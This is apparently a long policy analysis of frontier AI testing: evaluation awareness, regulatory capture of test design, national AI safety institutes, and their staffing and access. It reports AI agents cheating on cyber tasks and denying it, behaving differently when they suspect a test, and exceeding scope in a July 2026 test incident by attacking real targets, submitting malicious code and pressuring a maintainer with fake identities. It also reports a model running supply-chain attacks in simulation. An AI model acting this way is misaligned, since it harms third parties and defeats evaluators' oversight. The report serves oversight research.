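Faulty test environments can also make a model look weaker. The two models ran into bugs, such as missing or incorrect files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and UK AISI thinks more capable models probably would have. To find such bugs, someone has to read the transcripts, and testers often lack the time. Axios reported that the pace of AI development and the soaring cost of computing were already putting pressure on frontier model testers in July 2026.

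Scores can also be too high, because a model may have memorized a published solution or may cheat. The UK institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

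### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When the UK institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026).

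A regulator wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way, but the regulator can't assume so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly recognise tests, and also described a wider "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in one medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

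A regulator can't choose a safety margin without knowing the direction of the error in the test results. A stricter legal limit would compensate for models that behave better when they suspect a test, but models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description and an incorrect one moved its results in opposite directions.

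Developers don't always publish enough to settle the question. The blogger cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic did report that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But this awareness could have made those choices better or worse.

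A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it only reduces random error. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts when it detects signs of a test and 5% in ordinary use. With 20,000 test prompts, the interval would be about 0.9% to 1.1%, far below the 5% rate that the regulator needs to know.

A model judge's errors are easier to correct for than evaluation awareness, because people can grade some of the same answers and work out a correction. Doing the same for evaluation awareness would require a sample of the model's answers in ordinary use, which nobody has before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes a substitute. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model respond in its place, so that the test looks more like ordinary use. This seems promising for common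 failures, but it requires a company's private data. It also can't cover uses nobody has tried yet, and conversations in which someone tries to build a weapon are presumably rare.

A model that knows it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about such underperformance comes from reading the model's written reasoning. That reliance is worrying because UK AISI has found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

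Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. After a model in a British test attacked real people in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advised evaluators to take such conduct seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A regulator can therefore rely more on a bad result than on a good one, which is awkward for a law that permits release based on good results.

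### Do voluntary exercises correct their own faults?

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that these exercises found the faults cheaply. When Singapore's software misread some maths answers, no company lost a release and no court had to hear an appeal. This is a good argument if later exercises corrected what earlier ones found. Many of them did:

| Fault | Later correction | What remains |
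|---|---|---|
| Different output limits and scoring software | Common baseline settings in the cyber tests | Separately built test systems still give different scores |
| One run per test | Ten attempts in the cyber tests; ten runs in a 2026 follow-up | The fraud and leakage tasks of 2025 still had only one run |
| Model judge's verdicts could sway human graders | Singapore kept them separate | Graders still disagree on borderline cases |
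| A single judge that was too lenient | Two judges, then narrower grading questions | Questions of judgement still need people |
| Pass rates mixed safety with competence | Separate scores for each | An agent that never reaches the risky step still tells testers little |
| Literal translations | Some adaptation to local culture | Adaptation was incomplete |
| Agents noticed that their tools were fake | More realistic tools | Frontier models still often suspect a test |
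| Public test questions | New scenarios in 2026 | Testers published the new scenarios too |

The best evidence of progress is the 2026 follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Singapore and South Korea each built their own system and ran the same 12 office and customer-service tasks on three models, ten times each. They replaced general pass or fail grades with between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions per task. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The researchers checked a tenth of the runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

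That is a big improvement on the disagreements of 23% and 28% in the previous exercise, although the tasks and models were different. Small errors still add up. In Singapore's sample, the judge and the human grader agreed on every question in only 91.7% of runs. A law that required a model to meet all the criteria would have to use the 91.7% figure.

The institutes also separated safety from competence. If an agent never sent an email, they marked the question of whether the email leaked a secret "not applicable" and didn't count it as a safe result. The judge sometimes failed to make this distinction. It credited one agent with protecting the secrets inside some software reports, but the human grader pointed out that the agent had read only the titles and never opened the reports.

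Repeatability is still a problem. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the strongest model was both fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. Nearly all of this gap was in correctness, since the model was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's. For all three models, the two institutes' figures for fully safe runs differed by less than eight points, which could easily be chance with about 60 runs each. Two laboratories may therefore already be able to agree, at least roughly, on whether an agent leaks data. They may still disagree on how well it does its tasks, and tests for severe risks usually measure that kind of ability.

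Most of the faults the institutes corrected were ones they could fix themselves, with more runs, clearer questions or better worksheets, but evaluation awareness is harder to fix. The Singaporean and Korean institutes saw explicit signs of it in only one of their 12 tasks, a flight booking in which an agent decided the website was a demonstration and invented a reservation. But these were routine office tasks, not tests for severe risks, and the UK institute's figure of 96% came six months later from a more recent model.

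Voluntary exercises are less likely to reveal training for the test than any other fault. The network put its multilingual questions in Moonshot's public code repository, so any developer can train on them. This did little harm because no developer had much to gain from a better score. Once companies need a passing score to sell their models, every developer will have a reason to train for the test, and officials will learn how well the test works under that pressure only after the law takes effect.

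A regulator could protect the tests by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, but a company barred from releasing a model will want to see the questions it failed, and a court may well agree that it should. The regulator could let independent experts inspect the questions in confidence and publish them after retiring them. The joint exercises haven't tried this, although a voluntary exercise would be a low-stakes way to try it.

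## How much do AI companies shape the tests?

Keeping test questions secret does little good if the company being tested helped write them. Companies can influence a test long before anyone runs it, and can also influence who learns the result. It is much harder to establish whether this influence makes the tests worse.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, it isn't capture when a developer's biologist improves a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, even though the developer has influenced the test. A critic who alleges capture has to show that a company influenced a test, that the test serves the public badly, and that the first caused the second. Most of the available evidence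 concerns only whether companies have influenced tests.

### Seven ways to influence a test

1. Choosing the risks. Companies did this openly in Singapore's 2025 pilot. They also advised on the original AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation names Google, Meta, Microsoft and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) among those that took part in the consultation.

2. Writing the test items. Project Moonshot's design partners and contributors included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's Damo Academy, both of which develop AI models. The software company H2O.ai contributed too, according to its press release, *H2O.ai Collaborates With the AI Verify Foundation*. The foundation's list of partners doesn't say who wrote which questions, so it would be speculation to say that a developer wrote easy ones for itself. Moonshot also uses models from Meta and OpenAI to grade answers, so those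 companies' training choices affect which answers count as harmful.

3. Paying the tester. In Singapore's testing sandbox, a testing firm may charge the company whose application it tests. A firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Without the scores, outsiders can't check whether any firm has been.

4. Controlling access. Pre-release agreements with the US government are voluntary, so a developer can hold back a model, or supply only a version that refuses dangerous questions. One may suspect that a developer would do this to avoid a bad result, but a suspicion is all it is.

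5. Supplying staff. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies pay for some government posts that would otherwise have no funding. Another recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. These examples concern people who make laws, not people who design tests.

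6. Sitting on the standards committee. Here the evidence is better. Four Microsoft employees were on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias baked in* (2025).

7. Deciding what to publish. Singapore's sandbox keeps results between the company and its tester. Frontier developers also choose what to disclose about their models. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

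### Who controls the AI Verify Foundation?

AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes the foundation as a not-for-profit subsidiary wholly owned by IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. It opened with seven "premier members", according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). There are now nine: AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA.

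Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, only premier members vote. Each appoints one representative to a governing committee, which guides the foundation's strategy and sets the direction of its product roadmap. The nine premier members are IMDA and eight companies. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat hold two of the nine votes. A meeting needs two-thirds of the representatives and decides by majority, so if only six attend, four can pass a decision. Six representatives can also amend the charter, so the eight companies could in principle change it against IMDA's wishes.

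IMDA probably still has more power than the premier members. According to a note to the charter, they are not members of the foundation under company law and have none of the legal rights that come with membership. As the sole owner, IMDA could presumably overrule them. The charter doesn't show how much the foundation depends on companies' money, because it mentions no fees and leaves each member's obligations to separate agreements.

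Some members are open about why they joined. In AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, BGA, which promotes contact between businesses and regulators, calls the foundation "an opportunity for companies to shape" how testing and regulation develop. Others have something to sell, such as IBM, which said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that its AI governance platform supports the framework. Google's statement in the same document came from its head of government affairs for the region.

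Several features of AI Verify suit companies, above all the lack of a pass mark. But the 2022 pilot already had no pass mark, a year before any company had a vote in the foundation, so those votes can't explain it. The earlier consultation with Google, Microsoft and others might explain it, but so might the official reason, which is that AI and its testing are changing rapidly. IMDA's Starter Kit also contains advice that a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to have requested, such as a zero-failure threshold for illegal content.

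To trace a member's influence, a researcher would need to compare early drafts of the tests with what members asked for, but the committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. The software is open-source and contributors have to sign off their code, so outsiders can find out what companies added, though not which tests the committee decided not to build.

### Research on capture

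In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts separately.

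Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Influence on academics came up in ten, and companies' control of information in nine. The status of technology executives and engineers and influence on the media each came up in seven.

Several of the experts' examples of agenda-setting concerned measurement. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI, although it captures very little of the harm. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their critics, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics. A think-tank executive said companies' voluntary policies "essentially"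 set the agenda for regulation. If so, a legislature could adopt a developer's test simply because it was already in use.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that keep out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

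The interviews record what a small group of experts believed in early 2024, before OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the experts at random. Showing the interviewees a list of mechanisms probably also led them to mention more mechanisms.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws. The researchers state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. The count also depends on what journalists report, so it would probably miss a dispute over the wording of a test question.

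### Companies in European standards and the code of practice

The EU AI Act leaves many details to private standards bodies. For example, it requires the risk from a high-risk AI system to be acceptable but doesn't define an acceptable level. The European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards. Once the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The people who write the standards can therefore largely decide what companies have to check. These standards cover uses such as recruitment and do not set tests for severe risks from frontier models.

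CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 55% represented corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Corporations alone made up 38%, so the claim of a corporate majority depends on counting the consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. Consultants may also be more likely than others to advertise their membership. But the Commission told the group that industry supplied most of the participants, so the count is probably roughly right.

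A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also gain an advantage before discussion starts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

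The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. This shows what they want, but to prove capture we would need to find a specific clause that companies weakened.

The European Commission has some control over the standards. Its officials attend meetings as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to approve a finished standard. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But when the campaigners asked for the affiliations of the experts writing the standards, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing who employed them.

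Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision published in November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo a meaningful review before approval. The Ombudsman also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies have weakened the standards.

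The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to frontier models because it guides their developers on complying with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues say that industry took part in the drafting and that the code became weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional. Company pressure could explain this, but governments could also have objected, or the drafters could have changed their minds. The example also concerns human rights, so it doesn't show that companies weakened any test of whether a model could help with weapons or hacking.

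### The case for involving companies

Developers know things about their models that officials can't easily discover. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation desirable, since regulators need the expertise. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the companies that supply it have a stake in the outcome. A former congressional staffer gave the example of a cryptocurrency exchange that sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime to a hearing, where they mixed useful information with points that suited the company.

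Officials most clearly need companies' help when a test requires private data, such as the real conversations used to simulate a model's deployment. There is less evidence that they need developers to write the questions. The three institutes that tested Meta's Llama model found problems in their scoring by comparing work with each other.

Tests by outsiders can be faulty, as the bugs in the international hacking exercise showed. A developer's engineers might have found those bugs sooner, but another competent tester might have too. Companies can also be wrong about what is possible, as car manufacturers were about four-star crash ratings.

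Supporters also argue that companies will give access only to testers they trust. This is plausible while testing is voluntary, but nobody has compared the access that friendly and demanding testers get. If a law made access compulsory, trust would matter less, though a reluctant developer could still answer questions slowly or incompletely.

Excluding AI companies wouldn't make a committee neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry could also try to sway a regulator, because AI threatens their economic interests. Academics aren't always independent either. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), most academic computer scientists have at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. A committee with several competing interests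 and a public record of who proposed what may be a more realistic aim than one with no interests.

### Remedies and how far governments use them

Public toolkits such as Moonshot publish their test questions, while national security tests already use secret ones, as in the classified benchmark under the US executive order of June 2026. Even secret questions can leak to a developer if a tester sends them to a model that runs on the developer's servers.

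Governments commonly fund their own testers, such as the British and American institutes, but rarely fund private ones. Singapore has been working on a plan to cover part of private testers' fees, but the AI Verify Foundation says the money would go to the company that built or deployed the application. That would make testing cheaper without making the tester more independent, because the company would still be the client. A government could instead pay the tester directly and choose which firm tests which company.

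Disclosure of who pays is patchy. Consultants on the European standards committee can keep their clients secret, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to end this. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry's influence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well against trade secrets but much less well when a model can detect a test and change its behaviour. In that case, a regulator might know who paid for the test but not whether to believe the result.

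Independence standards would define unacceptable ties between testers and developers. They could forbid testers from owning shares in a client or accepting fees that depend on the result. They could also limit how much of a firm's income comes from one client, but this would be difficult for frontier models. A firm that tested only frontier models, with five developers as equal clients, would get 20% of its income from each. Under a 10% limit, it would have to find other work or public money to stay in business.

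Singapore's new accreditation programme assesses testing firms on technical competence, operational readiness, financial sustainability and company standing, but not on independence. The testing firm Resaro calls itself both a premier member of the foundation and "an independent AI assurance provider", TechNode Global reported. As a premier member, Resaro has a vote on the strategy of the body that accredits testing firms, including its competitors. The charter doesn't give the governing committee a role in individual accreditation decisions, so this is a potential conflict of interest and not evidence of favouritism. Barring testing firms from voting on anything to do with accreditation would deal with most of the potential conflict.

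There is still no agreement on how testers should show their independence. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists this among its questions for 2026. The organisation's working group on the subject includes employees of Microsoft, Adobe and Mastercard, along with testing firms and British officials. Hallensleben is also a member and is listed under both Resaro and CEN/CENELEC. The field has so few specialists that the same person can easily help write standards and work for a firm that sells tests.

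Rotation would require a company to change testers every few years, so that neither side becomes too comfortable. Singapore's accreditation expires after 12 months, but a testing firm can renew it, and the foundation mentions no limit on how long a firm may keep a client in its description of the programme. Rotation also requires enough testers to choose from. Two firms handled nearly half of the newest cases in Singapore's testing sandbox, and the choice of testers for severe risks is probably smaller still. Government testing bodies have a similar problem with staff who leave for industry. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter limits on such moves, but warn that governments also need people who understand the industry.

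Companies in Singapore's sandbox agree in advance to a public case study but don't commit to publishing their scores. A stronger agreement would let the tester publish the scores by a fixed date and let the developer remove only trade secrets and dangerous details. The developer would have to sign it before the first test, when it doesn't know whether the results will be embarrassing.

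## What have the national AI safety institutes shown?

The British and American institutes don't depend on fees from the companies they test, though the private testing firms in Singapore's sandbox may. The institutes still need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. If voluntary access can give a government the capacity for binding tests, these two institutes should provide the best evidence.

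In 2023 the UK government argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and it expected its new AI safety institute to supply "technical tools for governance and regulation".

### Staff, money and models tested

Britain's ministry responsible for AI had one AI researcher in June 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reports that the institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024, three months after its launch. It had also begun testing models before their release. Britain went from one researcher to pre-release tests in about eight months, well within the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

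Voluntary access only partly explains this speed. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented recruits. The institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust. The staff therefore helped the institute get access, and a government that signs agreements before hiring anyone shouldn't expect the same result.

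*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, first to CAISI and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
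| Start | November 2023 | February 2024 |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | Over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | "Tiny", by the Associated Press account; no permanent director in November 2026 |
| Tests | More than 30 frontier models | Dozens of evaluations |
| Companies with agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
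| Publication | Continuing, most recently in December 2026 | No longer publishes its reports on models |

The American count of evaluations comes from SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026), and the British count of models comes from CEPA. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither count measures how long testers had access to each model before its release.

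### What testers need from a company

In October 2024, after its first year, the British institute (AISI) listed what it needed from developers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The list starts with access to two versions of each model, the one the public will get and a "helpful only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Comparing them lets testers separate what a model can do from what its safeguards prevent. The institute also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task) and talk regularly with the company's own evaluators.

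Another request was that companies promise not to log the tests, to keep the questions secret.

Time was harder to agree on. The institute sorted its tests into three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and include manual elicitation, with some expert red teaming.
- Elevated tests take several weeks and can include full expert red teaming and uplift studies.

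A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next, so a model that raises concern at every stage could easily need more than a month of testing. If a company hands over its model two weeks before launch, the institute can finish the light tests but has little or no time to check whether a worrying result is a false alarm. A short window therefore does the most damage when a model most needs careful testing.

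The institute has two partial answers to this. It writes and reviews its test plans and drafts the report before a model arrives, so that testers can start at once. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, but it called how to define "similar" an open scientific question. In a binding regime, a developer could get approval for the proxy and then change the model's behaviour in a last round of training, so the law would need to say how much change requires a new test.

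In 2024 the institute considered the science "too nascent" for it to certify a model as safe. It planned to work towards thresholds that would set in advance which test results should trigger which precautions.

### Hacking tests that models outgrow

The institute's public record is strongest on hacking. It tests models on a set of 95 short tasks. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack. On a 32-step range, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

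Others sometimes overstate these results. CEPA describes the evaluation of Mythos Preview as a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s own summary reported improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated multi-step attacks. AISI explained that experts had built a chain of weaknesses into the ranges in use that spring. A way in therefore certainly existed, whereas a real network may not have one.

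The institute has since built a range without this flaw. Zero Energy imitates a company network whose design has gone through a security review, and it contains no route planted for an attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both Astra models solved the range, although it was the institute's hardest so far.

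This is good evidence of state capacity. Within months, models became too capable for one range, and the institute had the staff to build a harder and more realistic one. A regulator that had only bought a set of tests in the spring could have measured little with them by the winter.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models 122 times in total. As usual in its cyber tests, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

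In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

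Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The 21% figure for Mythos 5 isn't a reliable rate because the runs weren't independent, and some later runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. The OpenAI model, by OpenAI's account, reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public.

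The agents used an internet connection that the institute had given them so that they could download tools and have what a capable human attacker would have. None escaped from the isolated test environment or attacked the institute's own systems. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

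The design of the test made the agents' misbehavior worse. Nobody told the agents to keep their internet use within limits, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The institute wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Willison's criticism seems fair, at least of the decision to leave the connection unrestricted, because the institute was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

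### How quickly the institute noticed and disclosed it

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents closely enough to stop them, and the institute discovered the actions only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the activity took place, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. In October the institute published a study of why the model had behaved this way, and Anthropic published a separate study the same day.

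Private testers have had similar problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the British case was one of a growing series of disclosures that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside evaluation partner. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

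One of those four cases took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The British institute noticed its own incident in three days, so a government tester does not seem to be a worse custodian than a private one.

The incident is a warning for a binding regime, because a law that required more tests would also increase the number of places where people run powerful models with their safeguards off. An accreditation scheme should therefore check how well a testing firm contains models, as well as whether it can measure them. The British institute's new rules would be a reasonable starting point. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and the institute is introducing live monitoring that can block an agent during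 a run. It is also adding checks that every task has a legitimate solution. By October, AISI (2026) had reported extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

The institute later tested for the same kind of behaviour without using the internet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers placed it in scenarios where other language models played the computers, websites and people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that every action was simulated, so nothing the model did could reach a real system.

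In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra was told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but in 29.2% of runs it carried out a full supply-chain attack, corrupting software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

The rate depended heavily on the instructions. The institute took the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the underlying rate after the clearer instructions could be from about 3% to 19%. A company that deploys the model should write clear instructions but not rely on them alone.

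Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The simulation always replied automatically that it should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as permission. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the 29.2% is closer to a measure of how the model behaves when unsupervised, as many agents now are.

The institute's main caveat was that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Simulated tests avoid the risk of hurting people on the open internet, but they are less realistic and let a developer argue that the model was only playing along.

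That argument is weaker than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model's belief that its targets are simulated offers little reassurance if the model can persuade itself of this when the targets are real people.

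In a different simulation, Astra looked safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced 34 of the more serious warning flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better over a wide range of work and worse in one kind of situation. The British testers chose to examine that situation because of what had happened in July. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders choose some of the tests.

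### What the American agreements allow

The US institute published its first results jointly with Britain's institute in late 2024, covering pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It kept testing models after the Trump administration took over, as Axios noted in May 2026, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

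The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

The published terms allow the government to test models but set no minimum testing period. They don't commit a company to submit every model or a particular version of it, and they don't specify who decides whether to make the results public.

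The institute's publications give a hint about that last point. Since its 2025 renaming, they have included the report on DeepSeek and, in July 2026, a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both developers let anyone download their models, so the institute didn't need permission to test them or write about them. Testing an unreleased American model requires the developer's cooperation, and the institute may be reluctant to embarrass a company that could stop cooperating.

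The US institute has since stopped publishing such reports, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House has also kept its voluntary framework for testing frontier models out of public view.

The institute still releases some work through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks that it developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other agencies can use DualChem to examine a model, but the public and Congress can't learn from a benchmark what the government has already found.

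### Which other countries can test a frontier model?

According to CEPA, when Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that could examine it. Every other government had to rely on what Britain published, what the Americans chose to share, or Anthropic's own statements.

Singapore and South Korea have skilled testers, as their joint study of data leaks showed. But the study covered routine office tasks, so it doesn't show that either country could judge whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon. Public evidence suggests Japan is further from being able to do this. Its institute is best known for a guide and a tool for testing applications, though Japan also leads an AI safety project for the G7.

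An institute without special access can practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Australia and the EU AI Office did this alongside Britain in the network's hacking tests. In July 2026 the British institute found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are therefore close enough to the frontier for training staff and trying out methods, but testing them comes too late to inform the release of closed models with the same abilities, which would already have been public for months.

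Ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 it had taken its present name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science rather than safety. The new name is fairly accurate, because members compare methods but do not jointly decide whether a model is safe enough. They last met in Seoul in July 2026.

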